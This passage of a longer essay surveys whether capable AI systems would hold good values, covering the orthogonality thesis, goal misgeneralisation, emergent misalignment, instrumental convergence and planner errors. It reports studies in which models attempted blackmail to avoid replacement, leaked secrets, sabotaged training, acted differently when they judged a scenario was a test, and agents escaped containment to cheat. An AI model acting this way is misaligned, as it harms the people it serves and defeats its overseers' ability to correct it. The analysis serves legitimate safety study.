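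Street responds by giving up realism. On her view, called constructivism, the moral facts are whatever would result from applying a certain procedure to people's actual moral attitudes. Evolution therefore shaped the facts along with the attitudes, and there is no coincidence to explain. If she is correct, prediction becomes much more useful, because predicting what the procedure would produce amounts to predicting what is right. But someone still has to choose the procedure, and people's behaviour doesn't determine that choice, just as it doesn't determine what they want.

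### Checking a disputed answer in physics and in ethics

Physicists can find out that a model is right and the experts are wrong. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics that would each typically take a world expert up to about a day. Their best system, GPT-6 Astra with access to the web and other tools, solved 49. At first it seemed to have solved fewer, because several of its correct answers differed from the experts' solutions. When the researchers went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in those solutions, and the corrected versions all agreed with the model's answers.

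The experts conceded because the same rules applied to their work and the model's. An expert who redoes a derivation can find a mistake in it, whoever made it.

Suppose instead that a model's answer ranks the suffocation of farmed fish among the worst things people do, and the human raters mark it wrong. They can settle part of the dispute by checking, as with the physics problems. They may have believed that fish feel no pain, or misread the number of fish involved, and they can look these things up. They may also find a gap in the model's argument or a contradiction in their own views. But even if they accept all the facts and find no fault in the reasoning, they may still disagree with the answer about how much a fish's pain matters, and they can't settle that by redoing a calculation.

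Zhu and Lazar's work on MoReBench is the nearest parallel so far. There too, the experts' answer key contained faults, and the models' scores rose after the correction. But the faults were breaches of the benchmark's rules for writing criteria, so correcting them did not show that a philosopher had made a wrong moral judgement.

The best substitute may be what people conclude after they have learned the facts, heard the strongest arguments on each side, and had time to think. If people from very different backgrounds came to agree with the model about fish, even when this went against their interests, that would be some evidence that the model was right. A constructivist might hold that such agreement is what makes the model right. A realist who takes debunking arguments seriously would give the agreement less weight, since all those people share the same evolutionary history.

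Such a test would also have to distinguish good arguments from persuasive ones. If the model helps present the arguments, people may change their minds because it is good at persuading them, and Dillion and colleagues' result suggests that models already impress people as moral advisers. In physics, an expert persuaded of a wrong answer can still find the error by repeating the calculation.

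## Whether greater intelligence brings better goals

A system could answer every question about farmed fish correctly and still do nothing for the fish. Philosophers have argued for over a decade about whether a highly intelligent system could know what is right and still pursue other goals, and experiments on trained systems now provide some evidence.

### Three versions of the orthogonality thesis

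In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named the orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. If the thesis is true, an AI that predicts very accurately could have almost any final goal.

The thesis allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system couldn't store a complicated goal, and a system that could alter itself might not stay intelligent for long if its main goal was to be stupid.

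People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for claims of different strengths. The weakest is that highly intelligent agents with strange or terrible goals are possible. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* also describes a strong form, in which such agents are no harder to build than any others, apart from any difficulty in achieving the goal itself. A further claim, and the most important one for deciding whether to trust a real system, is that the agents developers actually build are likely to have bad goals.

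Bostrom's thesis is only that such agents are possible. He makes a separate engineering claim that it would probably be easier to build a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi than one that values human welfare.

Developers train AI systems on human writing and reward answers that people like, so any estimate of how likely a superintelligence is to have bad goals has to account for the effects of that training. Some people argue that a superintelligence will almost certainly have a bad goal because nearly all possible goals are bad for humans. Their conclusion would follow if developers instead picked goals at random from all the possible ones.

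### Planning with any goal

The main argument that such agents are possible concerns how planning works. A planner needs to predict what each action would lead to, and it needs a way of scoring the results. In the standard formula, it picks the action a for which

Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

is highest. This is the sum, over every possible outcome o, of the outcome's probability given the action multiplied by its score. Data about the world can improve P, but the same P works with any U. A navigation program that forecasts traffic can guide an ambulance to a hospital or a getaway car to an airport, and better forecasts help both drivers.

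Arbital uses a thought experiment to argue for the strong form of the orthogonality thesis. Suppose aliens credibly offered to pay people a million dollars for every paperclip they made. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many, and they would still harvest food in the meantime. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same problems, so it could be at least as good at solving them. The argument applies only to achievable goals, since no payment would enable people to make the number of apples on a table both odd and even.

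The thought experiment shows that making paperclips takes no special kind of reasoning. It is weaker evidence about how hard it would be to build an agent whose goal is to make them, because developers today produce a system's skills and goals together through training, rather than writing a planner and then inserting a goal.

An agent with a bad goal could also understand exactly what its makers wanted. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines an AI whose programmers give it the final goal of making people happy. The AI does so by putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. It may know that the programmers didn't mean this, but its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant.

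Language models now learn a fairly good concept of happiness from text, so developers no longer have to define it in code. But a system can have this concept without pursuing happiness, just as it can have the concept of arson without starting fires.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the standard argument for AI risk uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. The first premise of the argument is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon think the first premise is true of general intelligence, the broad kind that humans have, and the second is true of instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goals one has. If the premises are about different kinds of intelligence,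 the conclusion doesn't follow.

Müller and Cannon then ask whether instrumental intelligence could make both premises true. At Go, programs already have far more instrumental intelligence than any human, yet they threaten nobody because they consider only the board. To become dangerous, a program would have to think beyond the game and realise, for example, that it can't win if somebody turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier who finds good ways to carry out orders. General intelligence is more like the commander, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war.

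Müller and Cannon see no reason why a Go program that could think as widely as the commander would never think that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that it should avoid stabbing people because stabbing hurts them. People have such thoughts and sometimes change their goals as a result. Müller and Cannon think any line between the thoughts such a program could have and those it couldn't is arbitrary.

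Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent Go player could consider the claim that killing everyone would be bad without accepting it, and greater intelligence makes a system less likely to accept false claims. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then killing everyone is not bad unless it reduces the number of wins. If it instead means "reduces the world's balance of pleasure over suffering", the system can recognize that killing everyone is bad, but this gives it no reason to refrain, because its only goal is to win at Go.

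Häggström rebuts the charge that the argument confuses two senses of "intelligence". Noticing the off switch and bribing the opponent are both ways of winning at Go, so instrumental intelligence covers them. But he assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal such as winning, which is part of what the critics doubt, and he admits that this makes his reasoning a little circular. The two sides disagree less about the practical risk, because Müller and Cannon agree that highly capable instrumental AI could do great damage if people design or use it badly.

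### Reasons to keep a bad goal

Bostrom argues that a system that can think about its goals would usually have a reason to keep them. Häggström describes a system that wants as many paperclips as possible and is considering whether to care about preserving ecosystems instead. Until it switches, it judges both goals by how many paperclips they would lead to. Switching would lead to fewer, so it keeps its goal. Arbital gives the human example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to murder people, because he can foresee that he would then murder them and he doesn't want anyone to be murdered.

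A system may sometimes have reason to change its goal. Häggström imagines a powerful AI that threatens to destroy every paperclip unless a less powerful paperclip maximizer starts caring about ecosystems, and offers it a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agrees. The paperclip maximizer would then change its goal for the sake of the paperclips. Bostrom mentions a milder case, in which an agent adopts the goal of keeping its promises so that others will make deals with it. Both changes serve the old goal, so there is no general reason to expect the new goal to be morally better.

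Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, responds to the objection that moral reasoning develops along with other kinds. Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other, and he cites research on cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If he is right, a system might be unable to become superintelligent without also becoming good at moral reasoning. Dung replies that even a system that gave the best possible answers about what it ought to do, and wrote the best papers on ethics, might not be motivated to act on them. For example, a system whose only goal is making paperclips has no motive to change that goal to fit its moral conclusions.

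But people do seem to revise their final goals. Dung suggests that people's real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they don't revise. He adds that goals might be independent of intelligence in AI systems even if they aren't in humans. Häggström thinks people change their goals partly because they don't clearly know what their goals are, so they try different ones until something suits them.

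Language models may resemble people in this respect. They learn from writers with conflicting aims, and if a model has final goals at all, they may be vague and inconsistent. Such a model would have to resolve the conflicts, and further thought could change what it pursues. The argument that a system will keep its goals is strongest for a system with a single clear final goal, and nobody has shown that current training methods produce such systems.

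### Whether moral judgement motivates

Some philosophers, known as internalists, hold that moral judgement motivates by its nature. On a strong version of this view, nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to help a stranger without being motivated to help. If this view is correct, a system that knew what was right would have at least some motivation to do it.

Häggström accepts that his argument would fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and any such agent who knew them had to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it. Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers who specialise in the nature of morality, in which 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism but only 41% did so for internalism, while 45% favoured the view opposing internalism. The survey doesn't show how many hold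 both views, but Dung thinks realists are less likely than others to be internalists.

Dung argues that even strong internalism wouldn't make a superintelligence safe. He considers amoralists, who understand morality very well but feel no motivation to follow it. A professor of moral philosophy might give excellent advice about helping others and have no wish to help anyone. Internalists usually accept that such a professor could exist, but deny that she sincerely judges that she ought to help. They could likewise deny that a superintelligence that calls killing wrong while turning people into paperclips is making a genuine moral judgement, but that wouldn't stop it from killing people.

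Many internalists hold weaker views. Some think moral judgement motivates only people who are practically rational or psychologically normal, and some think that other desires can outweigh the motivation. A superintelligence might not meet those conditions, or might want something else more.

Bentham's Bulldog made a different realist case in 2023, in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*. It starts with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on Tuesdays. He would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than the mildest pain on Wednesday. Bentham's Bulldog thinks a fully rational person would see that the day makes no difference to how bad a pain is, and would stop making this exception. On this view, a superintelligence would likewise realise that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and would act accordingly.

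On this view, a system that becomes much better at reasoning in general should also become better at reasoning about goals, and should discover moral truths just as it discovers mathematical ones. Bentham's Bulldog adds that being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser proves little, since we can also imagine someone who rejects evolution but reasons brilliantly about everything else, and we don't expect a superintelligence to reject evolution. Bentham's Bulldog thinks the orthogonality thesis is about 50% likely to be true.

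Bostrom had already replied that the man who ignores Tuesdays may be irrational but can still be superb at predicting and planning, which is all that the thesis means by intelligence. His reply defends the claim that such agents are possible. It doesn't show whether training that makes a system better at planning will also give it sensible goals, which is the more practical question that Bentham's Bulldog raises.

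However, the comparison with evolution is weaker than it seems. A system that rejected evolution would make worse predictions about how bacteria become resistant to drugs, so training would tend to correct it. But a system could understand every argument against making paperclips, make them anyway, and still predict everything just as well.

Even if a superintelligence acted on objective moral truths, people might not like the result. Häggström cites a possibility from Bostrom's 2014 book, that the right thing to do is maximise pleasure. A superintelligence that acted on this might turn all available matter, including people, into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that if killing everyone were objectively good, people shouldn't try to prevent it.

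### Goals that shift as a system learns

Jessica Taylor, a researcher formerly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2024 that intelligence and goals are neither independent nor completely tied together. She calls this the obliqueness thesis. On her view, becoming more intelligent tends to change an agent's goals, but different agents don't all end up with the same ones.

One of her reasons is that goals depend on concepts, and learning changes concepts. Someone who wants to survive might think survival means keeping the same atoms. If they then learn that swapping one atom for an identical one has no physical meaning, they have to decide what they want to preserve. Knowing the physics doesn't settle that question, and two people who know it equally well might decide differently.

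Taylor also argues that we can't always separate an agent's beliefs from its goals by watching what it chooses. Suppose taking an umbrella is worth 4 points to Ann if it rains and −1 point if it doesn't. She puts the chance of rain at 25%, so taking the umbrella has an expected value of 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.25. Beth puts the chance of rain at 40%, but taking an umbrella in the rain is worth only 2 points to her, so her expected value is 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2. Both take the umbrella. Beth's odds of rain are twice Ann's (2 to 3 instead of 1 to 3). If she cares half as much as Ann about everything that happens in the rain, and equally about everything that happens when it's dry, they will always make the same choices.

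Scoring Ann's and Beth's forecasts over many days would show which of them is wrong about the rain. But nobody can score a forecast of how many observers the universe contains. On questions like that, an untested prior can affect an agent's behaviour in the same way as a difference in goals.

Taylor's arguments count against the strong form of the thesis, because they suggest that some goals fit a highly intelligent mind more naturally than others. They don't show that strange goals are impossible, or that the changes in goals are improvements. She guesses that intelligence and values are closely connected, but admits that it's unclear what such a guess measures.

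*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, argues that when agents compete and improve themselves, those whose goals promote intelligence itself should have an advantage over those with narrow goals. It accepts that paperclip maximisers are possible and that intelligence doesn't bring human morality. But it argues that an agent devoted to paperclips has to work out what counts as a paperclip each time its understanding of physics changes, and has to resist any improvement to itself that would alter its goal, while an agent that wants to become more intelligent has neither problem.

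The main example is human evolution, which gave people desires for status and exploration because these helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Combined with general intelligence, the same desires led to rockets and abstract mathematics. On this view, an AI's original goal is likely to broaden in a similar way.

Keeping a narrow goal could be only a very small disadvantage, though. A system that can colonise other planets should have little trouble keeping track of what a paperclip is, and it can make itself more intelligent as a means of producing paperclips. The author replies that selection might still favour agents that value intelligence for its own sake. That could be true of a long contest between nearly equal rivals, but one agent might win early and prevent rivals from appearing. The author calls this the crux, and argues that keeping such control would itself take more and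 more intelligence. A commenter pointed out that selection doesn't always favour intelligence, since ants have been enormously successful.

If the essay is right, trivial goals such as making paperclips are less likely to survive than people often assume. The author acknowledges that this wouldn't make humans safe, because a system that pursued intelligence for its own sake might not care what happened to them.

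### Skilled agents with the wrong goal

Evidence from trained systems helps show which goals are easy to produce. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximize a reward that developers specify. Dung notes that developers can train systems to excel at getting almost any reward, as long as it doesn't come too rarely. Some game-playing programs learned to score points by moving in circles indefinitely instead of playing the game as intended.

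This supports the claim that skilled agents with pointless goals are easy to build, at least for narrow skills. Dung leaves open whether developers could produce broad, real-world ability no matter which reward they used. He also notes that it is harder to say what final goal a system would have if it were trained in other ways, such as by predicting text.

An agent trained with a correct reward can still learn the wrong goal. In 2021, Langosco and colleagues described several cases of this, which they called goal misgeneralisation. In one, they trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but usually ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin.

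Collecting the coin and running to the right had earned the same reward in training, so the reward couldn't favour one goal over the other. The same underdetermination arises for world-models, and the remedy is the same. When the researchers put the coin in random places in a small share of the training levels, the agents ignored it much less often.

The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce a skilled agent with a goal nobody intended. It doesn't test Bostrom's point that an AI could understand what its developers wanted and not care, since these small agents had no such understanding.

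### Narrow training that changes a model's values

Experiments on language models come closer to testing that point. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time. It sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. The insecure code alone doesn't explain the misalignment, because it did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

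*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a larger effect in Llama-3.3-70B. Fine-tuning the model on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. Its average alignment score fell from 98.7 to 45.2, and its score on MASK, a test of honesty, fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

The experimenters then took a pattern of activations associated with honesty from the original model and used it to steer the fine-tuned one. Two versions of the method raised the honesty score to 79.4% and 74.6%, well above where it started, and reduced the rate of misaligned answers to 24.2% and 20.8%. The original model's pattern still worked, so the fine-tuned model had apparently kept much the same internal representation of honesty while becoming less honest. This fits Bostrom's distinction between understanding what people want and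 caring about it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a pattern that makes a model answer more honestly may not be the model's concept of honesty.

These results would be weak evidence about the orthogonality thesis if the training had simply damaged the models. Turner, Soligo and colleagues addressed part of this worry in 2025. They fine-tuned models on narrow sets of bad advice, such as bad medical advice, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, while 99% of the answers still made sense. But making sense is a low standard, and scores on demanding tests of knowledge and reasoning, before and after the training, would be better evidence that the models kept their abilities.

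Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied why emergent misalignment is stronger on some questions than on others. They found that a model's activations on particular questions before the narrow training predicted how aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. The training also shifted the model's activations in partly similar ways on the training prompts and the test questions. They also tried different learning schedules, but found no strong run that fitted the training data equally well and left the model with better values overall.

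Emergent misalignment supports the claim that a capable model can have bad values, and suggests that very little training can be enough to produce them. But it fits badly with the idea that developers can insert any goal they like into a planner. Developers who tried to change only how a model writes code also changed what it wrote about human slavery. This fits better with Taylor's view that a system's goals are mixed up with the rest of what it has learned.

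### More coherent preferences

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. Larger and more capable models made more coherent choices. If such a model preferred A to B and B to C, it was more likely to prefer A to C, and a single scale of values predicted its choices better. The preferences of more capable models were also more alike, perhaps because these models learn from much of the same text.

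Greater coherence did not mean better values. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued people's lives very differently depending on which country they lived in. The study is evidence against the idea that intelligence and goals are statistically unrelated, but it does not support the hope that more intelligent systems will have good goals. It is also limited evidence about goals of any kind, because a model may state a preference between two outcomes without doing anything to bring either about.

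### Capability or deliberate training

Better alignment test results for a developer's newest model than for the one before don't show that greater intelligence improved its goals, because the developer has usually changed the alignment training too. The effects of intelligence and alignment training are easier to tell apart when only one of the two changes, or when they have opposite effects on the results.

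OpenAI published a comparison of this kind in 2022, using versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on examples and ratings from people. Human raters preferred the answers of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The test measured how well models follow instructions, so it provides little evidence about their final goals, but deliberate training affected the raters' preferences more than size did. The emergent misalignment experiments also support the importance of training, since they made models' values much worse without changing their size.

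Capability might still help indirectly. A more capable model can better understand what its developers are asking for, so the same alignment training might work better on it. But it may also be better at recognising a test and working out which answers the graders want, so it could score higher without having better goals.

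## How a surviving error leads a capable system to do harm

A false belief or bad goal does harm only when the system, or someone relying on the system, acts on it. A more capable system can affect more things and find plans that a weaker one would miss, so the same error can do more damage.

### How errors enter a plan

A planner scores each plan by its expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's probability times its value. False beliefs distort the probabilities and wrong values distort how much each outcome counts, so either can change which plan scores highest.

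Suppose a system that runs a fish farm can stun the fish before slaughter or let them suffocate. Stunning costs 1 unit more. Suffocation does harm worth 10 units if fish feel pain, and the correct probability that they do is 0.9, so the expected harm is 9 units. A system that puts the probability at 0.01 expects only 0.1 units of harm, which is less than the extra cost of stunning, so it lets the fish suffocate. A system that has the probability right but values the harm at 0.1 units expects 0.09 units of harm and makes the same choice. Better evidence about fish would change the behaviour of the system with the false belief, but not the one with the wrong value.

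Planning also weights errors differently from training. Suppose a new process at a chemical plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an explosion that would do 10,000 units of damage, and a system puts the chance at one in a million. The mistake adds only about 0.006 nats to its expected log loss on that forecast. But the system estimates the expected damage at 0.01 units instead of 10, so it would approve the process to save one unit.

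### Why searching harder makes errors worse

A planner that picks the plan with the highest estimated value will usually get less than it estimated, even if its estimates are right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) explains that choosing the highest estimate tends to select the plan with the largest overestimate. Suppose all the plans are equally good and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-looking of 10 plans is overrated by about 1.5, the best-looking of 100 by 2.5, and the best-looking of 1,000 by 3.2.

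This alone need not do harm. If the plans' true values also vary with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking of 1,000 has an average estimate of about 4.6 and an average true value of 2.3. That is less than the planner expected but much better than a random plan, which is worth 0 on average. Smith and Winkler recommend using Bayesian methods to adjust the estimates. In this example, halving each one removes the expected disappointment. The correction works only if the planner is right about how much the plans' true values vary and how large its errors are.

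Considering more plans can make the result worse when a few errors are much larger than the real differences between plans. Suppose the true values vary as before, and the planner judges 999 plans in 1,000 exactly but overrates the remaining one by 10. The best-looking of 100 plans is worth about 2.3 on average, but the best-looking of 1,000 is worth only about 1.4, because the larger set will probably contain an overrated plan, which the planner will choose. A test of 100 random plans would miss the problem about 90% of the time. Finding KataGo's weaknesses at Go took a hostile opponent, but a planner can find its own errors just by searching for the highest score.

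In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues warn that standard training can produce an overconfident world-model, in which a planner discovers "false treasures" that don't exist. They propose averaging over all the theories that fit the data. For example, two theories might fit equally well, but a plan would gain 100 units under the first and lose 200 under the second. A planner that uses only the first theory will accept the plan, while one that averages the two expects to lose 50 units and rejects it. Averaging helps only if the planner gives reasonable weight to a theory that is close to the truth.

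### Wrong goals and instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that capable agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying in operation, gaining resources and keeping their goals unchanged. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that fetches coffee, which it can't do if someone has switched it off. Suppose the robot succeeds 90% of the time when it stays on, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off first. Its chance of success is 81%, and disabling the switch would raise it to 90%. The robot therefore has a reason to disable the switch even if it has no fear of death, and the same reasoning applies to other tasks it can't do when switched off.

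The strength of this tendency depends on the goal and the circumstances. A robot that has to fetch one cup of coffee has little use for extra resources, while an agent with an open-ended goal can nearly always use more. Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer, suggested that a system told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, might take over the Earth's resources to build more computers. But seizing resources may be riskier than trading for them, so even an agent that could use more will not always try to take them by force.

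Current systems show some evidence of this tendency. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio describes incidents in 2026 in which agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote an investigation of one incident, said the agents worked to get better internet infrastructure because it might be generally useful to them, rather than for one way of cheating.

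### Mistakes that the victims cannot report

A fish-farm system that puts the probability that fish feel pain at 1% may forecast harvests, prices and disease as well as any other. Its owner would see healthy profits and no sign of a mistake. A farmer with the same belief would affect one farm, but copies of the system could make the same choice on thousands. Research on fish nerves and behaviour could raise the system's estimate, but only if someone did the research and the system's prior allowed it to update on the results.

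A philosophical assumption can do damage in the same way. Suppose a government asks a system whether to bury nuclear waste in ordinary containers or in stronger ones that cost 1 unit more. If humanity has a long future, leaks from the ordinary containers will do 100 units of harm. If it has a short one, nobody will be alive to be harmed when they leak. On the ordinary evidence, the system assigns the two futures equal probability, so the stronger containers prevent an expected 50 units of harm and are well worth the extra 1 unit.

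Now suppose the system accepts the doomsday argument, which multiplies the odds of the short future by 1,000 under the figures given earlier. The system then calculates that the stronger containers would prevent an expected 0.1 units of harm, so it recommends the ordinary ones. If the argument is unsound, this is a terrible recommendation, but the system's record of predicting elections and storms would not expose the error, because a system that rejects the argument would have the same record. The people who could discover the mistake have not been born, and changing the containers may be impossible once the government has sealed the site.

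### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The proof that the Brier score rewards honest forecasts assumes that the forecast does not change the probability of the event. Some forecasts do change it, such as the election predictions Bengio and colleagues mention, which influence the result.

Suppose a bank's customers read a forecast of whether it will fail this month. If the forecast is low, they leave their money in the bank, and it has a 10% chance of failing. If the forecast is high, they rush to withdraw their money, and the chance rises to 99%. Forecasts of 10% and 99% would both be perfectly calibrated. But the expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.09 for the 10% forecast and about 0.01 for the 99% forecast. A forecaster whose final goal was a good score would announce 99%, making the bank almost certain to fail.

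With more power, such a forecaster could go further and make the world easier to predict, for example by cancelling a close election or limiting people's choices.

Training a system to predict accurately doesn't necessarily give it accuracy as a goal. A system that learns from a fixed set of past data can't improve its training score by changing the future. But Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, point out that an incentive to influence events returns if developers train a system on the outcomes of its published forecasts, or choose between versions of it by how accurate those forecasts turned out to be. Developers could easily choose between versions this way without realising that it rewards influence as well as knowledge.

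### What models do when they treat a scenario as real

Models' conduct may also depend on what they believe about their own situation. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes tests of 16 models from several developers, each acting as an email agent at a fictional company. In the main scenario, the researchers told the model to serve American interests. It then read emails showing that the company was moving away from that goal, that an executive planned to replace the model that day, and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model attempted blackmail.

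In another scenario, Claude Opus 4 had the chance to leak confidential blueprints to a rival company that shared its goal. It leaked them under each of eight goals, from 2% of runs when the goal was to put ethical principles first to 84% when the goal was individual autonomy. Very different goals can therefore lead a model to the same harmful act.

The researchers repeatedly adjusted the blackmail scenario to make misconduct more likely, and closed off most harmless ways for the model to protect its goal. The rates therefore don't measure how often models would misbehave this way in ordinary use, and Anthropic knew of no real cases at the time.

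In another version, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 that it was either in an evaluation or in a real deployment, and asked it to consider which before acting. It concluded that the situation was real in 21.4% of 500 runs and that it was an evaluation in 64.8%, and it reached no conclusion in the rest. It attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs it called real and 6.5% of those it called an evaluation.

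The difference is large, but it doesn't prove that the belief caused the blackmail. The researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached, and something else in its reasoning might have led it both to conclude that the scenario was real and to choose blackmail. Anthropic also cautions that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches a decision.

Changing a model's internal activations gives a better test because it is an intervention. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a developer's safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes such an experiment. When researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, it cooperated more with misuse, but its deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. The model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of the transcripts from an audit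 of its behaviour, according to *Overview*, from the same set of summaries.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has made substantial progress against the original blackmail behaviour, but they also found new kinds of misconduct. In one scenario, a model secretly sabotaged a training run it objected to. It did so about as often whether or not it had voiced a suspicion that it was being tested, though the number of runs was small.

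A model's awareness that it is being tested makes good results harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should take its awareness of evaluations into account. A model that mistakes a real deployment for a test might also do serious damage while believing that nothing is at stake.

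### Whether feedback comes in time

One reply to these examples is that a capable system learns from the consequences of its mistakes, which is true for many errors. If a system sets a bakery's oven to 450°F, the first batch of cakes will burn and someone will correct the system. Weather agencies can compare each forecast with the storm that followed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the reply works for beliefs but not for goals. In a passage quoted by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, he writes that "reality hits back at your wrong predictions", but not at a goal that fits the training cases and goes wrong elsewhere. A system with a false belief about ovens can learn from burned cakes that it is wrong, but a system that wants to burn cakes gets no reason from them to stop. If people punish it for burning them, it learns what people punish, which may not change what it wants.

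Developers can use feedback that reveals a wrong goal to retrain the system, as long as they notice the problem and still control the system. But a system that understands this has an instrumental reason to behave well until they can no longer correct it, so the feedback may come too late.

Even when the error is a false belief, feedback has to arrive before the damage is permanent. It comes too late for the chemical plant, where the first mistake is a disaster, and for the waste containers, which begin to leak long after the decision. With the fish, it may never come, because the owner measures profit and the fish can't complain. A system that is unsure about such a question can guard against being wrong by choosing a plan that people can undo, such as storing the waste where they can still reach it, but a system that is highly confident in the wrong answer will see little reason to accept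 the drawbacks of such a plan.

A related reply is that a badly mistaken system would fail before it became dangerous. For example, a system that misunderstood electricity could not take over a power grid. Some people also expect a sufficiently intelligent system to make almost no mistakes, because it could build simulations from a few well-tested laws instead of relying on patterns in its data.

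These are good reasons to expect a powerful system to be right about whatever its power depends on, but not about whether fish feel pain or whether the doomsday argument is sound, since an error about either would not make it less competent. Simulating a fish's nerves might help show whether it feels pain, but would not determine how much the pain matters. Systems could also, for a time, be excellent at engineering but poor at strategy, and so able to build something dangerous without foreseeing what it will do.

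### How much a small error in values costs

Yudkowsky has argued that value is "fragile", meaning that a future shaped by goals that omit even one part of human values could be almost worthless. Carlsmith discusses Yudkowsky's examples. A powerful system that cared about happiness but not about boredom might replay one perfect experience forever. One that didn't care about contact with reality might put everyone in a machine that simulates a pleasant life. One that didn't care about consciousness might fill the universe with flourishing beings that feel nothing.

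Katja Grace, an AI researcher, objects that these are very particular kinds of small error. The kind matters because leaving something out can be ruinous even when weighting it slightly wrongly would not be. Suppose a good life needs five things, and a planner has 100 units of resources to divide among them. It mistakenly leaves one out and spends 25 units on each of the others. If the total value is the sum of the square roots of the five amounts, the planner gets 20, compared with 22.4 for an even split, a loss of about a tenth. If the total value is the product of the five amounts, it gets nothing. But if the planner includes all five and only cares slightly too much about one, giving it 24 units and the others 19 each, even the product is about 98% of the best possible.

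The more general argument for fragility is that a slightly wrong measure of value may closely match the true one among familiar options, but extreme optimisation searches far beyond those options, where the two may diverge. Carlsmith notes that this argument isn't conclusive, because its supporters would have to say much more about when and why the two diverge.

Carlsmith also points out that the argument seems to count against humans too. Some of his friends would accept life in an experience machine. Two schools of utilitarians agree about most everyday choices, but one would fill the universe with bliss while the other, which cares only about preventing suffering, would prefer it empty. If any small difference in values were fatal, nearly everyone's values would be disastrous by nearly everyone else's standards. He thinks that a great many people, even with enormous power, would do far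 better than a paperclip maximiser.

The fragility claim is most convincing for an agent whose values leave out something essential and that has enough power to ignore objections. Where many people and systems share power, someone who notices that boredom or consciousness is missing can usually object before the whole future depends on the omission.

### Systems that stay uncertain about human values

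Russell's remedy for wrong goals is to build a system that tries to do what people want but remains uncertain what that is. This system has a reason to let people switch it off, because their decision to do so is evidence about their values.

Suppose a robot estimates a 60% chance that its plan is worth 10 units to its owner and a 40% chance that it would do 10 units of harm. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it first asks an owner who always knows whether the plan is good, she allows the good plan and stops the harmful one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. Asking is still better if she is wrong less than 40% of the time.

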